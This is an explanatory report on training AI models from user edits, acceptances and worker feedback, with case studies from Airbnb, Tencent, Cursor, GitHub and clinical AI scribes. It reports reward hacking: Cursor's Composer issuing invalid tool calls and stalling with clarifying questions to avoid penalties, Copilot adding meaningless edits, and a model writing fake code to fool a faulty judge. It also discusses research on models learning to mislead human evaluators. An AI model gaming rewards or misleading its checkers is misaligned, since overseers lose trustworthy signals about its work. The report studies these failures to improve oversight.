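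Misra and colleagues compared each method with the best method in each of the four settings, and took the largest gap as that method's worst case. The worst case was 0.87 for DPO, 0.58 for imitation, and 0.16 for both choosing during use and training on both signals together, so choosing has no clear advantage over combined training by this measure. The two methods fail in different settings, though. Choosing during use avoided the failure on emails (0.37 compared with 0.49), but did worse on summaries because some users got drafts from the weaker models while the program was still comparing them.

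The pattern was similar when a different language model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulated the user in the tests. Both simulated users applied a fixed list of preferences, and neither had to edit while other customers waited. Misra and colleagues leave a study with human editors to future work.

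## What happened when companies trained on users' corrections?

Several companies have trained models on real users' behaviour, but few used edit pairs. Edits are harder to use because somebody has to store, clean and interpret them, whereas accepting a suggestion takes one key press and leaves a clear record. Companies have therefore also trained on whether users accepted the AI's work, whether it survived later changes, and what workers said about it when asked.

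### Training on the edited text

Airbnb has used true edit pairs, which record a model's text before and after a person corrects it. A language model writes notes for its support agents, one bullet point at a time, while they handle a case by phone, chat or email. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes two uses for an agent's correction. The corrected bullet goes straight into the model's prompt, so later notes on the same case build on it. The software also logs both versions of the bullet for training.

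Some edits reflect only an agent's taste, so Airbnb filters edits before training on them. A language model checks each edited bullet, people check a sample, and a stronger model rewrites the bullets that fail. Airbnb trains only on pairs in which the revision clearly improves on the original.

With 8,000 examples and one round of preference learning, the model's completeness score rose from 0.824 to 0.842 and its truthfulness score from 0.995 to 0.996. GPT-4o assigned the scores, using 1,200 cases. By this measure, training on the edits mostly made the model leave less out, and truthfulness had almost no room to improve. But the measure is rough. In a separate audit of 522 cases, GPT-4o found about 73% of the truthfulness problems an expert had identified, and most of the problems it flagged were false alarms.

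Airbnb also reports that agents finished cases 3% faster with notes written during the case than with a summary written at the end. This comparison doesn't show how much training on edits contributed.

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Tencent trained its coding assistant, CodeBuddy, on what programmers eventually wrote where the AI had made a suggestion, keeping only the final version. The software records the code on either side of the cursor and waits until the programmer moves to another file or changes that surrounding code. It then treats the code between those two sections as the right answer, even if the programmer ignored the suggestion and typed something else. A language model trims this code to the piece the programmer needed at that moment, and the assistant learns to imitate it.

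The main experiments used 50,000 such examples. Over five months, the acceptance rate inside Tencent rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside users, a model trained this way reached 37.6%, compared with 25.0% for its predecessor. The internal figures are monthly averages, not a comparison of randomly assigned groups, so other changes may have contributed. The AI's share of all Tencent programmers' code rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so the assistant was probably also making fewer or shorter suggestions.

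Dong and colleagues had to decide how many training examples should have empty answers, which taught the model to suggest nothing. With 50,000 examples, one empty answer for every ten with code worked best. When the share of empty answers was higher, the model made too few suggestions.

### Cursor Tab and the value of silence

Cursor handled the same problem with a reward. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next change whenever she types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. She can accept the suggestion by pressing Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how they trained on these choices with reinforcement learning, which scores each output and makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

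Suppose Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion earns on average:

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

| Chance of acceptance | Average reward for showing it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.15 | Stay silent |
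| 25% | 0 | Either |
| 60% | 0.35 | Show it |

A programmer at the shop might be about to type the refund period in a project that doesn't mention it. Even a very capable model can't infer the number from the project, so it should usually suggest nothing. But *p* is the chance that she accepts the suggestion, not the chance that it is right. If 60 days looks plausible enough for half of all programmers to accept it, showing it earns an average reward of 0.25, and training will make the model more likely to show it.

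Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for a suggestion's size. The method requires reactions to the current model, so Cursor sends new versions to users throughout the day. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes one and a half to two hours.

Cursor released the resulting model on 12 September 2025, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Programmers mainly had fewer unwanted suggestions to read and dismiss, which helps them concentrate but doesn't show that the code they accepted was any better.

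### Counting what survives

GitHub optimised the original version of Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. In *The road to better completions*, the company explains that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, so it also began to count the accepted characters that stayed in the code. It reports that a later model raised this number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. During training, an early version wrote too many comments because the reward favoured longer suggestions, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

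Microsoft describes a newer Copilot model in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026). Users influence its training only indirectly. A language model grades each suggestion, and Microsoft adjusted the grader's instructions over 24 rounds so that its grades better matched users' decisions to accept or dismiss suggestions. When Microsoft also tried giving extra reward to responses with several edits, the Copilot model added meaningless edits, such as trivial comments.

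To test new versions, Microsoft counts how many accepted characters remain after 30 seconds and after five minutes. A programmer will have deleted an obviously wrong line by then, but a wrong refund period could easily remain for five minutes or even a year. In one round of tests, two candidate models met all the numerical criteria, but Microsoft's staff then tried them and found that the models interrupted too often, put new lines in the wrong place and duplicated code.

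User behaviour also depends on how the editor displays suggestions. Microsoft stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing in another form, and dismissals fell by 22% even though the model had not changed. Anyone looking only at dismissals might have concluded that the suggestions had improved.

### Composer's two ways around the reward

Cursor applied its approach to larger tasks with Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands at a programmer's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, and releases the new version if tests show no serious regressions. A programmer who has learned where Composer tends to fail may therefore be using a different version later the same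 day.

In randomised tests, Composer 1.5's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often. The post gives neither the starting rates nor how long an edit had to last to count as persisting, so it's hard to tell how much these changes matter. Responses also became about 10% faster, which might have made some users less irritable.

Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the reward. The first involved tool calls, the commands it issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer began to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a possible penalty. Cursor now counts these examples as failures. It doesn't explain how it found the problem.

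The second gap was in the reward for edits. Composer wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward pushed Composer back towards editing. Without intervention, the rate of edits would have dropped sharply. Cursor noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the rate.

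Composer's clarifying questions worked much like showing no suggestion does in Tab's reward. Tab's reward is deliberately zero in that case because the programmer just keeps typing, but someone who has asked Composer for a change still needs it after a clarifying question.

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model will find it harder to get away with such tricks among real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done will object, making each attempt in effect a bug report. This is plausible when a model keeps asking questions, since the user can see that nothing is getting done, but much less plausible when its code runs but contains a hidden error. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment left most silent defects in place, and if they had been Cursor users, the faulty edits would have counted as persisting.

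### Asking support agents for more

A second Airbnb project asked workers directly. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, report on a pilot with 40 support agents who answered messages from customers in the United States. For each message, the system searched Airbnb's policies, help pages and past cases, and a language model drafted two replies. The agent then gave four kinds of feedback:

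- which reply was better, and by how much
- whether they used a reply, and why
- whether the documents behind it were relevant
- what information was missing

The last two show why a draft was wrong, which an edit pair often doesn't. If the shop's worker could mark the old help page as irrelevant and attach the current refund policy, a developer would know to fix the search.

The pilot covered more than 5,000 cases. Airbnb used the feedback to retrain both the search and the model that wrote the replies, and compared the results with those from training on labels that people had produced outside live work.

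| Measure | Before | Separate labels | Live feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the top 75 | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Share of the top 8 documents that were relevant | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
| Helpfulness score of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Correctness score of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

The first two rows show the gains that Airbnb reports as 11.7% in recall and 14.8% in precision. Helpfulness improved by 8.4%, and agents' use of the suggested replies rose by 4.5%. The precision gain is smaller than it sounds, because about three of the top eight documents were relevant both before and after training.

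Separate labels produced roughly half or more of each gain in the table. The test cases also came from the live feedback, which may have favoured the model trained on it. The clearer advantage was speed, since an update took weeks instead of three months.

Asking agents which reply they prefer isn't enough. When Airbnb trained on the replies that agents clearly preferred, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the score for how well the model's citations matched the documents people had chosen fell from 0.123 to 0.109. Training only on preferred replies that agents had also used raised the citation score to 0.137, with a smaller gain in helpfulness. Agents may like a reply for its tone but be more careful about what they send.

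#### What it cost the agents

Each agent gave feedback on about 11 cases a day. The median time per step was between one and two minutes, which adds up to nearly six minutes per case and about an hour a day. The mean times imply almost three hours a day, though a few long interruptions could explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless report that these agents stayed about as productive as agents who gave no feedback.

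In a separate test on about 2,000 cases, agents who noted missing information during the conversation agreed with reviewers 76.5% of the time, compared with 63.9% for those who noted it afterwards. Timing made little difference for the other three steps. A support desk with live chat could therefore ask agents to note missing information straight away and leave the other steps until the customer has gone.

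The pilot was short, and Zhao and colleagues warn that agents could tire of giving feedback. They suggest brief, optional questions. They also propose measuring how much agents edit the replies, which they did not report for the pilot.

### What the figures leave out

| | Cursor Tab | Cursor Composer | Agent-in-the-Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Accepted or rejected | Includes whether edits last and users complain | Workers' answers to four questions |
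| Extra work for users | None | None | Several minutes per case |
| Time between updates | About two hours | About five hours | Weeks |
| Reason for a failure | Not recorded | Only if the user explains it | Often recorded |

Cursor can collect far more feedback than Airbnb because its users don't have to do anything extra, but it learns little about why a suggestion failed. Airbnb's agents can explain why, but only for a few thousand cases, and a filter discarded about a third of the examples before they reached the model that wrote replies.

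None of the three projects counted the errors that nobody noticed. If a programmer accepts the 60-day refund limit, Tab records a success, and so does Composer if the limit stays in the code and she doesn't complain. Airbnb's project comes closest to measuring accuracy because agents reviewed the replies for factual errors and compliance with policy, though they could only mark the errors they recognised.

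Airbnb's questions might still prevent some errors, since an agent who has to judge whether the refund policy is relevant has a reason to read it. The pilot didn't test whether the questions helped agents catch more wrong replies.

### Feedback on longer tasks

Most of Composer's tasks are still short enough for users to react within an hour. Cursor expects agents to work on longer tasks in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but "crisper", because the user would judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

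Rarer feedback would be a problem for Cursor's method, which needs large amounts of data because individual reactions are noisy. A verdict on a whole result also gives little information about its parts. If the shop's programmer rejects a new returns system after an agent has changed 40 files, the model still has to learn that only the refund limit was wrong. Dong and colleagues expect the same difficulty at Tencent for work that lasts days or weeks, when it becomes hard to trace which of the AI's proposals led to the final code.

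## When does an edit teach the model the wrong thing?

A customer asks whether her returned shoes have arrived. The support worker phones the warehouse, then adds "Your parcel reached our warehouse this morning" to the draft. The addition improves the reply, but the model was given only the customer's message and the refund policy. Training on replies like this one may teach the model to say that parcels have arrived when nobody has checked.

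Missing edits can also mislead training. If the worker overlooks a wrong refund period and sends the draft, the log will contain a wrong answer that she apparently approved. A company can search its logs for misleading edits, but it can't find overlooked errors this way because they leave no edit.

### Edits based on information the model lacked

The sentence about the warehouse is an ungrounded edit, because nothing the model was given supports it. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, estimated how common such edits are in medicine. They used data from 30,000 patient encounters in more than 50 specialties, in which an AI system drafted the clinical note and a clinician edited it. They looked at the part of the note that gives the diagnosis and next steps.

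A language model flagged 57% of the edited notes as containing at least one ungrounded edit. One of the researchers then reviewed 20 notes by hand and confirmed 80% of the flags, which suggests that just over 45% of the edited notes (0.57 × 0.80) contained an ungrounded edit. Because the review covered only 20 notes, the true share could easily be anywhere from a third to a half, and higher if the language model missed some ungrounded edits. A note counts toward this share even if only one of its edits was ungrounded.

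Jeong and colleagues classify edits in three ways:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the edit change medical content? | Clinical: "antibiotics" becomes "vancomycin" | Non-clinical: a paragraph becomes bullet points |
| Does the information the model had support it? | Grounded: adds a diagnosis from an earlier note | Ungrounded: adds a lab result the model never saw |
| Would most clinicians make it? | Global: corrects the main diagnosis | Personal: shortens "year old" to "y.o." |

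The second question applies only to clinical edits. An ungrounded edit is often accurate, because the clinician may have examined the patient or spoken to a colleague.

The refund correction is grounded if the model had the current policy. But if the model had only the outdated help page, training on the correction teaches it to contradict its documents.

### Testing what raw edits do to a model

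Clinicians' real edits are confidential, so Jeong and colleagues built a partly artificial dataset that other researchers can study. It uses 5,821 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, a public database of patient records. Three small language models used the notes from each stay to draft the section of the discharge summary that describes what happened in hospital.

GPT-5.5, a larger model, then played the clinician. It first changed each draft's medical content to match the summary a real clinician had written for that patient, so any medical detail it added came from a real summary. It then changed the style to match as well. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the edits and found all of them reasonable. They also judged that 21 agreed with the clinician's summary, while the other four didn't change medical content.

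The filter uses GPT-5.5 again:

1. It splits the difference between draft and edited version into single edits, each made for one reason.
2. It compares each edit with the patient's earlier notes and classifies it in the three ways above.
3. It undoes the unwanted edits by deleting additions, restoring deletions and putting back replaced wording.
4. It repairs any sentences this has broken.

Jeong and colleagues then trained the three small models to imitate the edited summaries, with and without filtering. The results for one of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, were:

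| Training data | Overlap with clinicians' medical terms (0–1) | Statements supported by the notes | Accuracy score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 90% | 3.39 |
| Raw edits | 0.38 | 75% | 1.94 |
| Ungrounded edits removed | 0.37 | 88% | 3.32 |

After training on raw edits, the model's summaries looked more like a clinician's but contained more statements that the record didn't support. Measured only by similarity, the training would have looked like a success. Filtering the edits kept nearly all of the gain in similarity and prevented most of the increase in unsupported statements. Training on raw edits also lowered the accuracy scores of the other two models, from 2.32 to 2.14 and from 2.92 to 1.95.

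The models were no more faithful when they learned from summaries that clinicians had written without a draft. So the problem comes from imitating people who know more than the model does, and it would also affect a team that kept only its final replies.

Nurse practitioners also compared summaries for ten hospital stays. In eight of them, the untrained model's summary was more faithful to the notes than the summary from the model trained on raw edits. When ungrounded edits were removed from the training data, the trained model did at least as well as the untrained one in nine. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the automatic scores.

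#### How good is the filter?

In 75% to 80% of cases, the filter agreed with clinicians on whether an edit was grounded, so it got at least one in five wrong. Such mistakes can reduce accuracy substantially. When Jeong and colleagues removed only three quarters of the edits the filter had marked as ungrounded, the accuracy score recovered to just 2.72, still missing nearly half of what it had lost.

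GPT-5.5 may also have found its own ungrounded edits easier to recognise. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the filter, the accuracy score recovered to 2.85 instead of 3.32. Real clinicians' ungrounded edits could be even harder to recognise. But some edits may have looked ungrounded only because the database lacks a note that the clinician had read.

The filter was much worse at recognising personal edits. Its labels matched the nurse practitioners' on 13 of 25 edits, about the rate expected by chance, and the nurse practitioners often disagreed among themselves. When Jeong and colleagues removed personal edits as well as ungrounded ones, the nurse practitioners found the trained model less faithful than the untrained one in four of the ten stays.

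Edits that reflect personal taste are a problem mainly when many people share a model. A doctor who likes bullet points may want her own assistant to learn to use them, but colleagues who share the model may not. In one translation experiment, a third of the students' edits were unnecessary, so such preferences could make up much of what a shared translation model is trained on.

Ungrounded edits can still be useful to a developer who doesn't train on them. If workers keep adding news from the warehouse, the shop could give the model access to the warehouse's records. The same edits would then be grounded, and the model could learn from them.

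### Errors that nobody corrects

Misra and colleagues give an unchanged draft a cost of zero, the best possible score, even if the worker missed an error in it.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and workers correct 30 of those and change nothing else. Of the 970 drafts they leave untouched, 70 are wrong, or about 7%. The 30% catch rate is close to the one third that physicians caught in Biro and colleagues' simulation.

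This alone doesn't make training harmful, because a model that learned to write exactly like the final replies would be wrong 7% of the time instead of 10%. The danger is that workers catch some kinds of error far more often than others.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of drafts contain a visible error, such as a garbled sentence, and workers catch 90% of these. Another 5% contain a hidden error, such as a wrong refund period, and workers catch 20%. A model update then removes all the visible errors but doubles the hidden ones.

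| Per 1,000 drafts | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Visible errors | 50 | 0 |
| Hidden errors | 50 | 100 |
| All errors | 100 | 100 |
| Corrections | 45 + 10 = 55 | 20 |
| Escaped errors | 5 + 40 = 45 | 80 |

After the update, the drafts are wrong exactly as often as before, but corrections fall from 5.5% of drafts to 2%, and errors that workers miss rise from 4.5% to 8%. The drop in corrections makes the update look like a great improvement. Corrections would have stayed level, as errors did, only if workers had caught both kinds of error equally often.

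Training that aims for fewer corrections favours replacing visible errors with hidden ones. Removing one visible error reduces corrections by 0.9 on average, while adding a hidden one increases them by 0.2. The model could add four hidden errors for each visible one it removed and still receive fewer corrections.

Training on edits discourages hidden errors more weakly than visible ones, so hidden errors don't necessarily increase. They become more likely when hiding an error is easier than avoiding it. Suppose the model doesn't know the refund period. If it leaves a blank, the worker always has to fill it in, but if it writes "60 days", she edits it only if she notices it's wrong. Training on edits therefore favours the guess. Amazon's Hindi translations changed in a similar way, becoming more fluent but slightly less accurate.

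The training method also matters. In this example, 50 drafts contain a hidden error before the update, and workers correct 10 of them. Imitation would train the model on all 50 final versions, 40 of which are still wrong. Scoring drafts by how much workers edited them would give those same 40 a perfect score. Preference learning would use only the 10 corrected pairs. The preferred version is the better one in all 10, but the 45 pairs about visible errors outnumber them, so the model would get too little information about hidden errors.

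### Do workers still edit towards the best answer?

Misra and colleagues' guarantees assume that users tend to edit towards the best answer. This can hold even if workers sometimes overlook errors, because it depends on how often they change 60 to 30 relative to how often they change 30 to 60. A worker who makes the right change in 20% of cases and the wrong one in 2% is ten times as likely to improve a draft as to spoil it, and so is a more careful worker whose rates are 90% and 9%.

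If workers never notice a kind of error, they make neither change, and the comparison gives no answer.

A bigger problem is that "best" here means least edited. If workers correct a one-word error in the refund period 20% of the time, the error adds 0.2 edits on average. If they also replace all seven words of a stiff but accurate opening 90% of the time, the opening adds 6.3 edits and counts as more than 30 times as bad as the wrong refund period. The model can therefore keep giving customers the wrong refund period even if the assumption holds and training works exactly as the theory predicts.

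### Models trained by fallible judges

No published experiment seems to have trained a model on real workers' edits and counted the errors the workers missed. The closest evidence comes from models trained on verdicts from judges who make mistakes.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) warned that if people check a model's answers carelessly, the model might learn to give answers that "look good to the evaluator but are systematically flawed". It suggested that a second model could write critiques to help people notice the flaws.

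Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models, one that answered questions about long stories and one that wrote programs. During training, an automatic score stood in for human approval. For programs, the score depended only on whether the code passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests.

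People who had a few minutes per answer then judged the models' work from before and after training. Their approval rate for the programs rose by 14 percentage points after training, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. In one version of the story task, people accepted 65% of the wrong answers after training, up from 41%. The trained model's programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for.

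Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious flaws in this experiment. The training program had cut the stories so short that in more than 85% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The automatic judge had no access to the story, so it could only reward answers that sounded right.

They repeated one version of the story task with a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the judge's score no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. That problem also disappeared with the newer model and the shortened stories, according to their post on ICLR Blogposts, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. They didn't repeat the tests with people, and they accept that training on human feedback can in general reward misleading answers.

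The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading. But the flawed set-up is still relevant to post-editing, because some workplaces resemble it. If neither the model nor the support worker looks at the refund policy, training can only favour replies that sound right.

Another experiment suggests that opposition helps judges. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that AI judges became more accurate when the models they were judging had trained to win debates, but found no such improvement when the models had trained to persuade a judge unopposed.

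#### The kind of error matters more than the number

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) controlled the judge's mistakes directly. They trained two small models on sums with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They used a program that had the correct answers to give the rewards, and built different faults into it.

When the judge made moderate numbers of random mistakes, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as good. Rejecting correct answers because of their format had a similar effect, since the models learned to use another format.

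When the judge accepted near misses, the models learned to get close to the right answer, and after about 50 training steps the judge accepted almost everything. The models then stopped improving well short of what they could achieve with a correct judge. A refund period of 60 days is this kind of near miss because it has the right form and a believable number.

In the worst case, the judge accepted any answer that contained the word "python". One model began writing fake code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

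The judge's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues also tried a judge that accepted near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than the judge that accepted both, but the models ended up worse, probably because it consistently pushed them in one direction.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) similarly conclude from 58 studies of automatic judges that an error does the most damage if the model can learn to produce it on purpose. One of the studies more closely resembles the case of the untouched drafts, because it treated a model's own wrong answers as correct. The model's score on mathematics tests fell by 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

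By that measure, the 7% of untouched drafts that are wrong in the first example might do little harm. But the wrong answers in that study were set in advance. In a workplace that keeps retraining its model, the drafts change, and so do the errors that workers miss. Gupta and Joshi describe a medical experiment in which this happened with a weak AI judge. As training went on, the share of the judge's newly credited points that were wrong grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a stronger judge.

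They also cite a study in which judges who were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while those who were at least 92% accurate improved it. These thresholds don't carry over to post-editing. If 10% of drafts are wrong, a worker who approves everything unread is right 90% of the time. A worker who catches 30% of the errors and leaves the correct drafts alone is right 93% of the time.

These studies are indirect evidence about people. Most used mathematics problems, and 44 of the 46 that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Workers also differ from one another and can learn what to look for, whereas a faulty program makes the same mistake every time. But if a whole support desk relies on the same outdated policy sheet, its mistakes will be just as systematic.

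### How could a company correct the signal?

Jeong and colleagues' method filters edits, so it would miss a draft that nobody edited. A company could extend it by having a second model check unedited drafts against their source documents before adding them to the training data. This would catch the "60 days" error if the documents included the current policy, but not if both models had only the outdated page.

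#### Waiting for the outcome

The shop discovers some errors later, for example when it refuses a late refund and the customer complains. It can then correct its record of the draft and train on the corrected record, if it can still trace the complaint to that reply.

Outcomes also miss some errors. If the draft had said 14 days instead of 60, a customer on day 20 would probably have kept the shoes and never complained. Training on complaints alone could therefore teach the model to understate what customers are entitled to. Outcomes also take time to arrive, which is a problem for companies that update their models every few hours.

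#### Asking an expert

An expert can check some of the untouched drafts against the policy. After the update in the second example, about 8% of them contain a hidden error, so an expert who caught every error would need to read about 250 of them to find 20, the same number the workers corrected in all 1,000 drafts.

Egashira and colleagues' results suggest that even occasional checks can help. When a correct judge replaced the faulty one in every tenth training step, the models that had stopped improving mostly recovered. The model that had collapsed needed a correct judge in every second step. In most cases, the models learned to give right answers but also kept the habit that fooled the faulty judge, so a shop that stopped its audits after a good year could see the old errors return.

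Which drafts the expert reads may also matter. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model graded its own answers and training eventually collapsed. Supplying correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented the collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they picked them at random. The shop could sensibly have the expert read replies that mention money or deadlines. It would still need some random checks, because it can't target kinds of errors it doesn't know about.

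#### Combining edits with other signals

Misra and colleagues got their most reliable results by combining several signals from the same edits. This helps when one training method fails, but the signals all depend on what the worker noticed. If she overlooks the refund period, it is missing from the target, the preference and the cost.

Another signal adds more if it misses different errors than the edits do. A test of the refund function can catch an error the programmer overlooked, and Airbnb's question about whether the right documents were used can expose an outdated help page behind a reply the agent liked. Models can also learn to exploit added signals, as Cursor found when Composer put off risky edits by asking questions.

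A company can also help workers notice more errors. Highlighting, for example, helped translators correct more of the planted errors. If it raised the support desk's detection rate for hidden errors from 20% to 60%, the 100 hidden errors after the update would lead to 60 corrections instead of 20. Fewer wrong replies would reach customers, and the model would get more examples of the mistakes it most needs to unlearn.

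## Can edit logs show whether anyone is checking?

The number of edits depends on both the quality of the drafts and how carefully people read them, so a company needs other information to know which has changed. When highlighting helps the support desk correct 60 drafts per 1,000 instead of 20, the workers are catching more errors in drafts of the same quality, but a manager who sees only the edit log might conclude that the model has got worse.

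### What a company loses when edits are silent

Even so, a log of edits is much better than no log. If workers correct a wrong fact in 30 of 1,000 drafts, the shop knows that at least 3% of the drafts answering its customers' questions were wrong. The true share is higher if workers missed errors in other drafts. If the shop keeps only the final replies, it has no such figure and has to rely on whatever tests the developer ran before release.

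A log can also give early warning. If workers normally correct the refund period in 2 of every 100 refund replies, but correct it in 15 of every 100 the day after a model update, the shop could return to the old model by evening. Without the log, each worker might think she has just had a run of bad drafts. But the warning depends on workers noticing the errors.

The third thing lost is evidence of who prevented harm. In workshop slides published with Lee's *AI in Clinical Practice*, the rheumatologist Jinoos Yazdany describes a patient who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. They decided to stop the drug, but the AI scribe, software that drafts a note from the recorded conversation, wrote "Continue tacrolimus."

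If a doctor changes "continue" to "stop", the patient comes to no harm and nobody files an incident report. The hospital can use the edit pair to count the correction as an error that a person caught. Otherwise, a manager deciding whether doctors need so much review time sees only the minutes they spend. Lee warns that if a doctor misses such an error, the next AI system to summarise the patient's notes may treat it as confirmed history.

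### The UC Davis pilot

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports on 31 physicians at UC Davis Health in California who used an AI scribe for 7,545 clinic notes in July and August 2024. The physicians rated 356 of the drafts for errors. They found no serious risk to the patient in 94.7% of these and no problem at all in 68%. The most common problem was missing information, in 18% of drafts.

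The scribe's vendor supplied the editing figures, which it calculated much like HTER. Physicians changed 9.0% of the words in the median note, and individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left 14.9% of notes unedited.

Physicians may have changed little because there was little to correct, or because they weren't checking. A June commentary in Medical Economics (2026) argued from the same figures that people are tempted to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right.

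Since 68% of the rated drafts had no problem, physicians may have read every unedited draft and rightly left it alone. They could also have signed those 143 notes unread. In that case, seven or eight of the notes would have contained a serious error, assuming the drafts were no better than the rest. Taylor did not match edits to errors note by note, so the pilot can't show which happened.

The 94.7% figure also describes the drafts before anyone corrected them, so it isn't evidence of checking. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 contained a serious error, and nobody knows how many of those errors remained when the physicians signed. The true number of drafts with serious errors may be higher, because the physicians rated drafts from their own visits and couldn't report errors they had overlooked.

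Taylor suggests tracking the shares of unedited and heavily edited notes to spot changes in physicians' vigilance. This takes little effort and could help a hospital decide when a closer review is needed, but the hospital would still have to do the review. It would also need better data, because the vendor could supply note-level figures for only 960 of the notes.

### Few edits, many edits

Researchers have sometimes treated a small number of edits as a good result. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* reports that the average number of revisions fell from 1.36 to 1.26 after physicians got an AI writing assistant, and presents this as a sign that the AI had not harmed documentation. The change did not differ significantly from the control group's. The same decrease would have occurred if physicians had started to read less carefully.

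A low edit rate can mean that reviewers are missing errors. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot at NYU Langone Health on 100 hospital admissions, in which residents (doctors in training) edited a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones. The senior physicians who then reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in the AI-drafted ones.

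Heavy editing doesn't prove that the checking is useful either. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested a system called g-AMIE, which drafted notes from simulated consultations for primary care physicians to review. The physicians thought that 40% of the note sections they assessed needed an edit for a clinically significant reason. But many of the edits shortened long notes, and independent evaluators who compared edited and unedited notes found no significant improvement in the diagnoses or treatment plans.

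Shortening also seems to explain much of the editing at the University of California, Irvine. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, compared 71,173 sections of AI-drafted notes with the final versions. The final notes had 28% fewer everyday terms and 29% fewer medical terms than the drafts. The researchers had expected clinicians to replace everyday words with medical ones, such as "high blood pressure" with "hypertension", but such replacements accounted for only about 1.2% of the everyday terms clinicians deleted.

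Clinicians also edit for reasons other than correcting errors. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) list billing codes, legal requirements and professional style alongside accuracy.

Collecting more editing records won't show whether a low edit rate means good drafts or careless readers. *Evaluation of an AI medical scribe after 236,153 notes* (2026) combines editing records from 1,295 clinicians with survey answers from 177 of them, and even with that many notes, a low edit rate could still mean either.

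### Looking at the kind of edit

A hospital can learn more if it separates edits by what they change. Garcia-Agundez and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Yazdany and others at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), developed *A Framework to Monitor Editing of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Medical Documentation*. The framework uses three distances between the draft and the final note, based on wording, meaning and clinical content. These examples show how the three should differ in principle:

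| Edit | Change in wording | Change in meaning | Change in clinical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Continue tacrolimus" becomes "Stop tacrolimus" | Small | Large | Large |
| A paragraph becomes a bulleted list | Large | None | None |
| The doctor deletes a remark about the patient's holiday | Medium | Medium | None |

Tracking clinical changes separately would keep stylistic edits, such as shortening long paragraphs, from hiding a drop in medical corrections. But Jeong and colleagues consider all three distances coarse proxies for meaningful edits. A large clinical change may also be ungrounded.

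Yazdany's slides cite this work under the question of whether editing is changing over time, and show the patient's history separately from the assessment and plan. Yazdany never uses the AI's assessment and plan, because writing that section is "part of my process for critical thinking". Software comparing the draft with the final note would therefore record an almost complete rewrite of that section each time, even if the draft had been correct.

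If clinical edits fell over six months, the hospital wouldn't know from that alone whether the scribe had improved or the doctors had stopped checking its drafts.

### Telling good drafts from inattentive readers

After the model update described earlier, workers in the shop corrected 2% of drafts, and another 8% went out with an error. The edit log would show the same 2% correction rate in a shop where only 2% of drafts were wrong and workers corrected them all.

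#### Blind audits

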